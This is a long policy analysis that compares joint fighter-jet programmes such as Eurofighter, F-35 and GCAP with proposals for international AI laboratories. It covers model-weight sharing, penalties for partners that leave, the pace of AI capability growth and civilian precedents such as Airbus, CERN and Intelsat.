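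| What the partner holds | The day after a cut-off | A year later | Changes it can still make |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remote access | No service | No service, unless it has found another supplier | None |
| Hosted copy | Usually no service | Possibly an old model, if a local operator holds the key | Few |
| Weights | Full service, within the limits of its own computers | The same model, now well behind the frontier | Further training, new filters and new uses |
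| Weights, training code, data and staff | Full service, within the limits of its own computers | A newer model, if it has enough chips | Any, including a complete retraining |

Most allies have remote access to an AI model or a hosted copy of it, which puts them in a weaker position than an F-35 operator. If an ally held the weights and was then cut off, it could keep using the model as it slowly became outdated, much as an F-35 operator could keep using its jets. Unlike an F-35 operator, it could also adapt the model itself while it looked for a replacement. Countries can already get this protection from models with published weights, if they are good enough for the work.

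American developers have little reason to hand over the weights of their best models, which a foreign government might leak or a thief might copy. Chicago Policy Review recommends that any agreement with allies treat access to hosted models separately from transfers of weights, and notes that American control is weakest once the technology has spread. An ally might get further by asking for the weights of last year's model. It could keep them on secure government computers as a reserve, and the developer would lose less if they leaked.

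Equal partners in a joint laboratory could demand more. To match GCAP's freedom of modification, every member would need to hold at least the weights, and a member that wanted to go on developing models alone would also need the training code and data. The laboratory could send each member all three after every major training run. However, each extra copy would be another target for spies, and members would also need people who understood the files. Members could rotate their researchers through the main team and bring some of them home after each model.

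A middle power that instead sends researchers to an American laboratory should check what those researchers could still do after an order like the one in June. Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom may have helped build Fable 5, lost access to it along with everyone else, and under the directive they could not have regained it before the controls ended.

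## What happens when partners leave

France left the project that became Eurofighter before it had committed any money. Germany tried to leave seven years later and found it would have to keep paying. The F-35 programme expelled Turkey, although Turkey wanted to stay. Canada remained a partner while it spent more than a decade deciding whether to buy the aircraft.

| Partner | Cause | Timing | Cost to that partner | Cost to the others |
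| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| France (Eurofighter) | Wanted a lighter aircraft and control of the design | 1985, before any development agreement | All of the Rafale's development | Two years of talks, and a new rival for exports |
| Germany (Eurofighter, stayed) | Soviet threat gone, reunification to pay for | 1992, during development | DM375 million for the changes it demanded | About two years' delay |
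| Turkey (F-35, removed) | Bought a Russian air-defence system | 2019, during production | Its aircraft and about $9 billion in expected work | $500–600 million to replace its suppliers |
| Canada (F-35, stayed) | Cost, changes of government, later distrust of Washington | From 2010 | Old fighters in service for longer | Very little |

### France and Germany

The French departure probably surprised few people. An earlier plan for a joint European fighter had collapsed in 1981, partly over leadership and the choice of engine (Ritchie, 2025, *Eurofighter Typhoon*). France had also withdrawn from the British-led Tornado. In July 1983 the head of Britain's arms-sales office warned that the French would again want to lead the design and suggested building the fighter with Germany and Italy alone, but Germany insisted on including France.

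By February 1985 the companies had produced two designs. Dassault's weighed 9.25 tons empty and the other countries' weighed 9.75 tons. *Eurofighter 2000* (Voß and Brzoska, 1996) traces this difference to a dispute about what the aircraft was for and whose industry would lead. France also expected a lighter aircraft to sell better abroad, and each side wanted to protect its own engine maker's design.

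France left more than a year before the remaining governments signed their first agreement in October 1986, so it had no development bill to settle. The others had to do without its money. Under the square-root rule, going from five equal partners to four raises each one's bill by about 12 per cent. But negotiations became easier. In 1983, German and Italian officers had complained to a British colleague that four countries could have agreed on the first requirements in less than half the time. Spain might also have left, but the other three guaranteed it work in proportion to its payments and protection against cost overruns.

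The partners had already spent about £5 billion when Germany's defence minister, Volker Rühe, proposed in June 1992 that they replace the aircraft with a smaller and cheaper one. His British counterpart, Malcolm Rifkind, told MPs that a redesign would add at least 20 per cent to the price and up to eight years to the schedule (Hansard, 1992). Rifkind was defending his own programme, so his estimates may be somewhat high.

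Rifkind accepted that Germany had a legal right to stay out of production. But Germany had promised to pay for development to the end, and still owed about £1 billion. It needed a new fighter in any case, and Rifkind agreed that it might buy this one later at a higher price.

The partners could have avoided these debts to one another by stopping together. But in October Britain announced that it would continue alone if it had to, and proposed a three-country project to Italy and Spain. Voß and Brzoska think this ruled out a joint cancellation. If Germany had left, it would have had to finance an aircraft that other air forces would fly, and it decided to stay at least until development was finished.

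Germany did shrink its part in the programme cheaply. The German parliament's budget committee twice refused to pay the DM375 million ($270 million) bill for Rühe's delay and the simpler German version before giving in, according to FlightGlobal. Meanwhile, Germany cut its planned order by 70 aircraft, which it could do because the early figures were not binding. At DM100 million each, the most the government was willing to pay, that would save DM7 billion.

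Germany's hesitation also delayed its partners. In 1997 Italy would not approve production until Germany had firmly committed, according to Jeziorski, an aviation journalist in Munich. The German parliament approved the funding on 26 November, and Italian committees followed on 9 December.

Voß and Brzoska also considered a more orderly way out, in which Germany, Italy and Spain could have bought Typhoons assembled only in Britain, and Britain would have bought tanks, warships and helicopters from them in return. This would have been cheaper than four assembly lines, but each government would have had to close factories at home and trust the others to do the same.

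### Turkey and Canada

Turkey had been an F-35 partner since 2002 and planned to buy 100 aircraft. It also ordered the S-400, a Russian air-defence system. The United States feared that operating the two together would help Russia learn how to detect the F-35. The first S-400 parts arrived in Turkey on 12 July 2019, and five days later the United States announced that it was removing Turkey from the programme.

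Turkey said it had paid about $1.4 billion towards the F-35. Lockheed Martin formally handed over the first Turkish jets in Texas in 2018, but they stayed in the United States for pilot training and never reached Turkey. Because the programme's leader held the aircraft, Turkey had little to bargain with. The US Air Force later bought eight of the jets intended for Turkey.

Turkish companies were harder to remove. They made more than 900 different parts, including sections of the fuselage, and the Pentagon expected to spend $500–600 million, a small sum for a programme of this size, on finding and preparing other suppliers. It let the Turkish companies complete existing contracts because stopping them at once would have disrupted the assembly line. The United States had enough orders of its own to carry on without Turkey's. Turkey had hoped to earn about $9 billion from the work over the life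 of the programme. In 2025 its president suggested to Donald Trump that Turkey could return, but American law still barred the transfer of F-35s to Turkey as long as it kept the S-400.

Canada changed its mind about buying the F-35 several times without leaving the partnership. In 2010 a Conservative government announced that it would buy 65, but two years later it suspended the purchase after the state auditor criticised its cost figures. Justin Trudeau won the 2015 election after promising not to buy the aircraft. His government kept paying Canada's yearly partner contribution, which let Canadian companies continue to bid for work. In the meantime, the air force bought second-hand fighters from Australia. Trudeau's government ordered 88 F-35s in January 2023. His successor, Mark Carney, ordered a review of the purchase in March 2025, when Canada had committed funds for only the first 16.

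Canada's reversals over buying the F-35 did little harm to the other partners, because no Canadian factory had a guaranteed share of work that depended on Canadian orders. Under Eurofighter's stricter rules, each reversal would have forced all the members to renegotiate how they divided the work. Canada eventually placed an order, but losing 88 aircraft would have done more harm to a programme with only three or four buyers.

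### How Britain got out of buying 232 Typhoons

The Eurofighter partners never agreed on a simple fine for leaving. The British government planned to settle cancellation terms in the contracts with industry, according to Hansard (1987). If it cancelled, it would be liable for the British share of the work under those contracts and for 33 per cent of the international administrative costs, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1988). A country that lost interest during development therefore still had to pay its share.

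The four governments took on larger obligations on 22 December 1997, when they committed themselves to building and supporting the aircraft. Britain expected its share of production and initial support to cost about £11.5 billion (Hansard, 1998). The partners would order 620 aircraft in three batches, called tranches. When an MP asked what Britain would owe if it skipped the third, the minister replied that the four countries would first have to agree on how to divide the costs and savings (Hansard, 2003). The cost of leaving was therefore not fixed in advance, and the countries that stood to lose from Britain's departure would help to set it.

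By 2008 Germany was fully committed to its order and Britain had become the reluctant partner, FlightGlobal reported. Britain had signed for 144 Typhoons and had 88 still to order. The air force had already ordered all the Typhoons it needed, according to Airforce Technology, but cancelling the third tranche would cost nearly as much as taking it. In May 2009, when the Treasury wanted to abandon the programme, Barker put the possible penalties at more than £2 billion.

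Britain escaped most of the obligation with the help of a new customer. Saudi Arabia was buying 72 Typhoons, and 24 of them came from Britain's second tranche. In July 2009 Britain signed for 40 third-tranche aircraft, but 24 of these replaced the ones sold to Saudi Arabia, so the Royal Air Force's fleet grew by only 16. Britain said it was under "no obligation" to buy the 48 it had not ordered. According to FlightGlobal, it could point to a clause in the 1997 agreement that capped each country's liability at a fixed sum. The aircraft had become more expensive, so the British production budget for 232 now covered only 160.

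The other partners were short of money too. The four countries were due to buy 236 aircraft in the last tranche, but in 2009 they settled for a smaller purchase worth €9 billion, according to Defense Industry Daily's *Eurofighter’s Future*.

Britain had reduced its Typhoon order, but it would probably have bought even fewer if it had been free to choose. The National Audit Office reported in 2011 that the ministry would receive its 40 new aircraft from 2013 and retire its 53 oldest Typhoons by 2019. The new ones were better at attacking ground targets, so the money wasn't simply wasted.

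### The right size for a penalty

A penalty for leaving can both help and harm a joint project. Suppose four countries are building a fighter and each has €5 billion left to pay, with €3.5 billion for its own aircraft and €1.5 billion for its share of fixed costs such as engineering. If one country leaves, the other three must cover its share of the fixed costs.

Country A decides that its aircraft are now worth only €4.5 billion to it. It would lose €0.5 billion by staying, so without a penalty it leaves. The others then have to pay €1.5 billion more, and the four countries together are €1 billion worse off than if A had stayed. A penalty of more than €0.5 billion would have kept A in the project.

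If A instead values the aircraft at €3 billion, it loses €2 billion by staying. That is more than its departure would cost the others, so the group as a whole gains if A leaves.

| Value of the aircraft to A | A's loss if it stays | Others' loss if it leaves | No penalty | Penalty of €1.5 billion | Penalty of €2.5 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| €4.5 billion | €0.5 billion | €1.5 billion | Leaves | Stays | Stays |
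| €3 billion | €2 billion | €1.5 billion | Leaves | Leaves | Stays |

A penalty equal to the harm A causes gives the better result in both cases. The larger penalty makes A buy aircraft it doesn't want. If all four countries feel as A does in the second case, they lose a total of €8 billion by continuing, but none will leave first. They could cancel together, but a single member that still wants the aircraft can refuse, as Britain did in 1992.

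Partners seldom know these figures. A government that wants to leave will say the aircraft have become useless to it, and the others will exaggerate the damage its departure would do. Agreeing in advance on a formula for what the leaver owes, such as its share of fixed costs already under contract, would at least spare them the argument Britain faced over Tranche 3.

### Leaving GCAP

A GCAP member must consult the others before it withdraws. If it still wants to leave, it notifies the British government, the treaty's depositary, and its membership normally ends 12 months later. These terms are in article 65 of the text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The member must meet its commitments until that date, and unpaid costs, legal claims and the duty to protect secrets continue afterwards unless all the members agree otherwise. The treaty sets no penalty for leaving, and leaves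 the exact commitments to a separate arrangement between the governments.

The cost of leaving depends mostly on which contracts the GCAP Agency has signed. If a partner gave notice on 1 January 2027, it would leave a year later, about when Edgewing's current £4.6 billion contract runs out. By then it would have paid its third of that contract, roughly £1.5 billion, and might owe little more. The other two partners would each have to pay half of all later development costs instead of a third.

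Leaving will become more expensive as the Agency signs longer contracts, particularly for production. This is sensible, because a country can still leave while the partners are finding out whether the aircraft is any good. But it gives Britain and Japan little protection if, for example, Italy's parliament refuses to approve the next instalment of its €18.6 billion.

If a departing government refuses to pay, the others can only consult it, as in any other dispute about the treaty. The treaty also has no procedure for expelling a partner. If one of the three did something comparable to Turkey's purchase of the S-400, the other two could still withhold secrets or stop approving contracts.

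### Canada, Germany and the price of admission

New members can replace the money and orders lost when a partner leaves. GCAP's founders must agree unanimously to let the Agency negotiate with a candidate, and also to admit one. Outsiders can hold exploratory talks or contribute money without becoming members, under rules that the treaty leaves to a further arrangement.

Canada is still only an observer in GCAP, and Germany has yet to choose between that programme and a new European project. Saudi Arabia has sought a place since 2023. Newdick (2026) writes in *Germany And Spain Launch ‘Team Gen 6’* that India has also hinted at interest, but that its record of buying Russian aircraft would worry any European partner.

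A fourth equal partner would save each founder about €2.5 billion, but if work were divided in proportion to funding, each founder's companies would lose development work worth the same amount. A founder's finance ministry would welcome the savings, but its industry ministry would be unhappy about the lost work. Production orders from the new member could make up for some of the loss, but the companies would have to give up contracts now for orders in the 2030s.

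To make room for a new partner, the founders also have to take jobs away from particular teams. Douglas Barrie of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research institute, told Newdick that finding Airbus a role in GCAP would be difficult now that the industrial structure is in place, and that admitting both Germany and Spain would disrupt the timetable. Japan was already worried about the programme's pace.

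Canada would probably be easier to accommodate than Germany, because it has no company that designs fighters. The founders could offer it parts production, weapons testing or maintenance without changing the design. Germany would order many more aircraft, but it would also bring a company that has just spent years fighting for a larger role in FCAS. The founders could charge Germany for part of the work already done and limit its companies to contracts that have not yet been awarded. Germany might then doubt that joining offered it more than simply buying the aircraft.

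### Team Gen 6

On 12 June 2026, within a week of the FCAS fighter's collapse, Airbus launched Team Gen 6, a group of German companies that includes the engine maker MTU and the radar maker Hensoldt. It is working closely with five Spanish companies, including Indra and ITP Aero. The group wants to build an alternative sixth-generation fighter (the generation after the F-35) under German and Spanish leadership.

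So far it is an industry proposal that no government has ordered. Airbus gave ministers several options and asked for guidance. Jean-Brice Dumont, who runs its military aircraft business, said one lesson of FCAS was that companies must show a project can work industrially as well as technically.

Barrie doubts that Germany and Spain could develop a fighter alone. He expects them to need 300 aircraft at most, and more likely 250. Even if development cost only half of GCAP's estimated €55.8 billion, it would add about €112 million to the cost of each of 250 aircraft. Barrie thinks the two countries are more likely to partner with Sweden's Saab than to join GCAP. The Swedes seem to want an aircraft between the latest Gripen and the Typhoon in size, which would suit Germany and Spain, while Britain and Japan need longer range and more room for weapons.

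Team Gen 6 also shows what FCAS's former partners took with them. Airbus still has the studies of how to divide tasks between a crewed fighter and its drones. By 2029, it plans to have a Eurofighter ready for service that can direct drones. It did not get Dassault's knowledge of how to design a complete fighter.

### Buying off a member of an AI coalition

Leicht worries more about the United States offering members incentives to leave a joint AI laboratory than about members losing interest. The United States could offer one country large data-centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls. Leicht names Britain as the ally most likely to qualify for such an offer, and wonders whether it would refuse. Leicht therefore leaves Britain out of the founding coalition, because losing a half-committed member later would do more damage than starting without it.

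Leicht's rule that members can't take back their initial contributions is meant to prevent this. Members would receive shares in the laboratory in return, and would lose those shares if they left early.

A member is harder to lure away when it has less left to pay. Suppose a country has promised €40 billion for shares that will be worth €100 billion if the laboratory succeeds and nothing if it fails. With an even chance of success, the shares are worth €50 billion on average. If the country has paid nothing yet, it expects to gain €10 billion by staying, so an American offer worth €11 billion would win it over. If it has already paid €30 billion that it cannot recover, it owes only €10 billion more and expects to gain €40 billion by staying, so the offer would have to exceed €40 billion.

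Early payment works much less well if members lose confidence. If the chance of success falls to one in ten, the shares are worth €10 billion on average, the same as the country still owes, so almost any offer would persuade it to leave. If it had paid the full €40 billion at the start, it would still want €10 billion to leave. But its money would be stuck in a laboratory that would probably fail, much as the larger penalty trapped country A. The partners could reduce this risk by keeping some of the money in reserve and letting a large majority of members close the laboratory and return what was left, instead of requiring every member to agree.

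Money is the easiest contribution to secure, provided it has already left the national treasury. If a government only promises to pay next year, next year's parliament may refuse to fund the payment. Partners could put the cash in a jointly controlled account outside the contributing country, and the company's rules could cancel a departing partner's shares without a lawsuit.

Data centres are harder to deal with because they stay in the host country when it leaves. A member hosting a fifth of the chips in Leicht's plan would have $55–60 billion worth of equipment on its soil. The partners could copy the GCAP treaty, which protects the organisation's property from requisition and confiscation. But the host's own police and courts would have to respect that protection, and a government that had decided to break with its partners might ignore it. It could also cut off the electricity. Spreading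 the chips over several countries limits what any one of them can seize, as Leicht recognises, though too many sites would make training less efficient.

Turkey never got to take its F-35s home, but if an AI coalition had given every member a copy of the model weights, it could not recover them from a member that left or make that member prove that it had deleted them. The departing member could promise secrecy, as departing GCAP members must, but still keep a copy without telling the others. The partners could instead give the weights only to sites under joint control, but members would then lose the independence they had joined to gain.

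A coalition also could not stop researchers from going home with what they had learned. It could defer part of their pay for several years on condition that they stayed, and the other members could offer them visas. Some would stay with the laboratory after their government left. A country that had sent only a few specialists would then lose much of its know-how, while one that had kept a full team at home could start again with its copy of the model weights.

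The strongest sanction against a departing country would be to withhold the next model. The country's existing copy would fall behind within months, and the country would have to buy or build a replacement. Washington could weaken the sanction by including access to American models in its offer, and the sanction would fail completely if the country took so many chips or researchers that the remaining partners could no longer build the next model.

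## Where AI differs from a fighter aircraft

Some of the lessons from fighters depend on facts about aircraft that are not true of AI. A fighter takes more than ten years to develop, and each one has to be built in a factory. Air forces decide in advance what they want, and only governments buy the aircraft. The countries that develop a fighter together usually have companies that have developed one before. Advocates of joint AI development have not worked through how these differences affect the comparison with fighters, so any judgement about which lessons still apply is an inference.

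### Thirteen years and a few months

AI companies release new models much faster than governments develop fighter aircraft. Britain, Japan and Italy launched GCAP in December 2022, less than two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The three governments took a year to sign their treaty, almost another year to approve it, and until April 2026 to place a joint contract. They expect the aircraft in 2035. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). It released Fable 5 in June 2026, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a test of a successor, Fable 5.2, on 17 November.

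METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks their progress with a measure called the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an AI agent should complete half the time. According to METR (2026), the horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours.

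If the horizon doubles every d months and governments negotiate for T months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) before they sign. For a two-year negotiation, the three rates give very different growth factors.

| Doubling time | Doublings in two years | Growth | What 27 hours would become |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 196 days | 3.7 | 13-fold | About 2 months of full-time work |
| 4 months | 6 | 64-fold | About 10 months |
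| 3.6 months | 6.7 | 102-fold | About 16 months |

The table extends a trend and is not a forecast. One problem with extending the trend is that doublings are not equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was much easier for them than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Six past doublings are therefore weak evidence of how hard the next six will be.

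The starting figure is also uncertain. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because few of its test tasks were that long. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) varied METR's assumptions about how long the tasks take people. This changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

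More important for governments, the trend comes mostly from software tasks whose answers a computer can check. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Epoch AI also finds the recent acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares an extrapolation of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The extrapolation implies that the best models in September can complete tasks 26.7 hours long with 80 per cent success, while Naam's central estimate from OpenAI's data is about 12 minutes. Critics have replied that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible and that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. Even a much smaller gap would matter to a ministry that wanted AI for ordinary office work.

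The trend could also bend upwards. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though METR would not have been surprised by any figure between 1.3 and 3 times. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

AI's prices are changing as quickly as its abilities. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a 75 per cent score on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates of the annual decline, ranging from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold depending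 on the test and the level of performance.

If costs fall 13-fold a year, work that costs a government €1 million today would cost about €6,000 after a two-year negotiation. A country that needs only today's abilities therefore has little reason to hurry to pay for a joint model. But keeping up with the leaders is getting more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and that this spending is growing fourfold a year. Leicht's plan for a frontier laboratory allows about $70 billion a year for chips and data centres. At its current growth, Anthropic would pass that rate early in 2027. The comparison is rough, since Anthropic also has customers to serve and its spending cannot quadruple every year for long. Still, it suggests that a budget agreed at the start of a negotiation may be too small by the end.

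Because of this difference in pace, AI partners cannot quarrel for years and still end up with something worth having, as the Eurofighter partners did. The difference also strengthens the case for letting a small team decide without asking several governments, but it weakens the lesson that partners must settle everything before they start. The FCAS partners spent nine years finding out that they could not work together, whereas AI partners could build one modest model in a year and then decide whether to continue.

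### One aircraft at a time, or a file

*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on an OECD website, compares training a model to writing a book and using it to printing copies. It argues that countries should therefore train a model together and each run it themselves. The comparison needs correcting, because copying a model costs even less than printing a book, but running it costs much more than reading one.

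Most of a fighter's cost comes after it has been designed. Britain expected to pay about twice as much to produce its Typhoons as to develop them. Partners could share the development cost, but each had to pay for its own aircraft. If another country joins an AI partnership after training, the others can send it the trained model's weights in minutes, and it doesn't have to wait for a place on a production line.

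Copying an AI model is cheap, but running it requires computers. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Most countries could serve their ministries and hospitals with a small fraction of that capacity. They could also run each new model on the same machines, whereas an air force has to buy a new fleet to get the next fighter. Cheap copying therefore strengthens the argument for sharing development costs, as long as the partners need the same model.

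Copying also makes it harder to reserve the benefits for the countries that paid. A fighter programme can exclude a country by not delivering the aircraft, as happened to Turkey. An AI partnership can keep its weights secret, but outsiders may soon have something similar. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics chip trailed the frontier by a year or less on several measures. If that continues, a country that pays nothing will be about a year behind the members.

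Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to press for an end to open releases once models become dangerous enough, as governments restricted nuclear technology and cryptography. They also note that open models can carry restrictive licences. Meta's licence for its Llama models, for example, forbids most military uses. A partnership would be worth much more if there were no open models, but its members would have to pay for it before they knew whether that would be the case.

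Because AI models are easy to copy, they are also easier to steal and use than a fighter design. A spy who steals a fighter's drawings still needs a factory, special materials and engineers who can understand them. A thief who has a model's weights and enough computers can run the model the same day. Even a model with a trillion weights fits on a portable drive. Abecassis and colleagues report that the most advanced closed models have already passed risk thresholds that call for strong protection of their weights.

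Every additional site that holds the weights increases the risk of theft. If each site had an independent 3 per cent chance of losing them in a given year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one loss that year would be 3 per cent with one site and about 26 per cent with ten. Real sites would differ in security, and a thief would target the weakest. The GCAP partners want each country to hold what it needs to modify its own aircraft. An AI partnership that did the same for every member would expose all of them to the mistakes of the least careful one. Copying the weights therefore makes an equal partnership cheaper but less secure. Keeping them at two or three well-guarded sites would be a reasonable compromise, though some members would then have to trust others to run the model for them.

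### Requirements and research

An air force can usually describe the aircraft it wants. Its requirements may change, as when the Typhoon's buyers later paid to add ground-attack capability, but the designers start with a range, a payload and a date. A frontier laboratory has to choose its direction while it works. It might plan in January to use most of its chips for a larger model, then want to move them by April because small experiments in March suggested that more training on problems with checkable answers would work better. If a contract specified the larger model, the laboratory would have to renegotiate or build a model it no longer wanted.

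Officials would find it hard to judge the choice of a new research direction, which Newsroom America gives as an example of work whose success is slow to confirm. This is why AI companies struggle to train models to make such choices, and a government agency would have the same trouble writing an acceptance test for them. Leicht argues that researchers will join a laboratory only if they trust its leaders' "research taste" and believe the leaders will be free to act on it. Leicht would copy the organisation of the leading AI companies because no other structure has produced a frontier model.

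Tan and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from the failures of European research consortia. They write that a competitor needs one product strategy instead of 20 research agendas sharing a limited budget. These consortia divide research topics among partners much as a fighter programme under *juste retour* divides parts of the aircraft.

A government could try to specify results instead of methods, by asking for a certain score on a recognised test. Cotra's forecast shows why this is difficult. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March Cotra thought that guess was much too cautious, because of the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6. In November METR reported 27 hours, close to the original guess, but it had moved to a new and harder set of tasks. If a contract had set a target of 24 hours in January,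 the parties could now dispute whether the laboratory had met it.

Tests based on particular jobs are more promising. Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. A health ministry could similarly test systems on writing discharge letters or planning appointments and pay only for one that passed, without specifying how to train the model.

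A body like the GCAP Agency would therefore be more useful for buying applications than for directing research. Trappier's argument for one clear leader is stronger for AI, because a laboratory has to make more decisions that nobody can specify in advance. The FCAS partners should have agreed on the aircraft before they paid for much of the work. But AI partners cannot agree on the details of a model two years ahead, so they should first agree on who will choose those details and what would justify replacing that person.

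### What the partners bring

GCAP's founders and France all had companies that had built fighters, but the middle powers have no AI company with a comparable record. Leicht writes that Europe lacks "a frontier lab and the compute to train one", the two things that matter most.

Money alone has not produced such a laboratory in the United States. Leicht points out that Elon Musk's xAI was renting a large computer cluster to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, and that Meta's AI laboratory was in trouble despite the company's wealth. Abecassis and colleagues blame Meta's struggles on a shortage of leading researchers. They see this as an opportunity, since many such researchers come from middle powers. But a partnership with plenty of chips could still fail if it cannot recruit them.

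A joint AI programme would not start with plenty of chips. In October 2025, American AI clusters had computing power equal to 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to the paper by Abecassis and colleagues. China's had 231,000, and those of the other six G7 countries had 79,000 between them, about a fourteenth of the American total. The absolute numbers are already out of date. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, an American company, shipped Google-designed chips equal to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone. China has tried to make its own chips, but Huawei's new data centre in Inner Mongolia has only 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American one.

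The partnership would also need American AI to build its own models. Leicht expects AI agents to do most of the work in an AI laboratory by 2027, but Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing rival ones. Fighter designers do not seem to face this problem, as there are no reports that Edgewing's engineers need Lockheed Martin's permission to use their main design tools.

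Advocates can point to some useful early cooperation. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* cites a project between France's public supercomputing agency and the University of Bristol on training models without moving data across borders. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 specialised chips, but that is less than 1 per cent of the 3 million in Leicht's plan.

Spain's engine makers showed on the Eurofighter that starting from behind is not hopeless, but they had Rolls-Royce to learn from. An AI coalition of middle powers would have no member that had already built a frontier model, so it would have to hire that experience from American companies. Of the five differences, this one most weakens the case for building as equals. It strengthens the case for joining a leader, but only if the leader is willing to teach. American officials were unwilling to do so when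 Japan wanted the F-16's flight software.

### Who buys the result

A fighter programme can count on its own governments as customers. They may cut their orders, as Britain did with the Typhoon, but they will not let their air forces switch to a better aircraft every few months. But companies and individuals choose their own AI models, and many already pay for American ones. According to Epoch AI, revenue per employee in May 2026 was about $14 million at Anthropic and $6.5 million at OpenAI, higher than at any other technology company in the Forbes Global 2000.

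The leaders can put this money into the next model. Leicht thinks a joint laboratory would start with governments and high-security companies as its main customers, and that reaching the frontier would help it for only about three months unless it could also sell products. Its members might have to push their own companies to use its models. That could build a large home market if the models were good, but if they were worse than American ones, every company that had to use them would be at a disadvantage.

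Falling prices leave an AI laboratory little time to earn back its development costs. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a new level of performance falls by about 66 per cent a quarter at first. At that rate, a laboratory that sold €100 million of work in its first quarter would get €34 million for the same amount in the second and €12 million in the third. Lower prices would attract more customers, and the laboratory's own costs would fall too, but it could not wait for buyers as Dassault did with the Rafale, which entered service with the French navy in 2001 and won its first export order in 2015.

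Norway and the other junior partners in the F-35 programme gained influence because Lockheed Martin wanted their orders. Commercial demand makes such orders less important to AI companies. A contract worth $400 million a year would be very large for a small country, but it would cover only about 1 per cent of what Anthropic now spends on computing. Governments would have to bargain with something scarcer than money, such as electricity, chip-making machines or permission to operate.

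A joint AI laboratory that found customers would have an advantage over a fighter programme, because a company with thousands of paying users can survive an argument over a national budget. GCAP nearly ran out of money in 2026 because one finance ministry was late. The commercial freedom that Tan and colleagues want for the managers of their proposed company would help it find customers, but governments might not respect that freedom while they were still providing most of the funding.

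### Airbus, CERN and Intelsat

Advocates of joint AI development usually cite civilian precedents. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* names CERN, Airbus and ITER, an international fusion project, as examples to learn from, but does not examine how closely they resemble AI. Tan and colleagues defend Airbus as the best model and treat ITER as a warning, because changes in political and financial support have delayed it. They admire the openness that helped CERN keep its members' support, but think a "CERN for AI" would have the wrong incentives for making a product and too little access to capital. Leicht borrows only Airbus's public ownership.

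Intelsat is a less familiar precedent. Several governments founded it in 1964 to run communications satellites together. An American company, Comsat, managed the system and at first held about 61 per cent of it. Other countries' shares grew as they used the satellites more.

| | Airbus | CERN | Intelsat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time | 5 years from the founding agreement to the first airliner in service | 14 years from approval of its largest accelerator to the first beam | 8 months from agreement to the first satellite launch |
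| Copying | Factories build each aircraft | Anyone can copy the published results | Members share the capacity of each satellite |
| Specification | Airlines can say what they want | Scientists change their experiments as results arrive | Telephone companies can say how many lines they need |
| Starting position | Experienced aircraft makers, American engines | Experienced physicists | The United States had nearly all the technology |
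| Demand | Airlines with a choice of supplier | Member governments | Telephone companies that paid for what they used |

Airbus is the closest match to AI on demand, because it had to win customers from Boeing. It once went more than a year without an order in the 1970s. The first Airbus flew with General Electric engines, which shows that a product can succeed with a vital American part. But Airbus's members already knew how to build airliners. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that aerospace in the 1960s differed from AI in important ways, and that Airbus later had failures, such as the A380.

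CERN is the closest match to AI on specification because its scientists can follow unexpected results, although its engineers must fix the design of accelerators years ahead. CERN's results, like AI's, are easy to copy, but CERN wants people to copy them, whereas a frontier laboratory would have to keep its weights secret. In this need for secrecy, AI is closer to a fighter than to any of the three.

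Intelsat is the closest match to joint AI development in starting position and speed. Comsat had ordered the first satellite before the governments signed their agreement, so the partners did not have to create an industry. Equal partners could not copy this speed, because it came from joining a leader. For allies that want more than a customer's rights in American AI, Intelsat's arrangement looks better than the F-35's, because their shares and votes could grow with their use of the system.

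They would need the United States to agree. In 1964 it had a practical reason to do so, because a satellite call from New York to Paris needed a ground station in France, and Comsat, the American satellite company, could not offer a worldwide service without foreign partners. An American AI company can answer a question from Paris using computers in Texas, so it does not need a French partner to serve users there.
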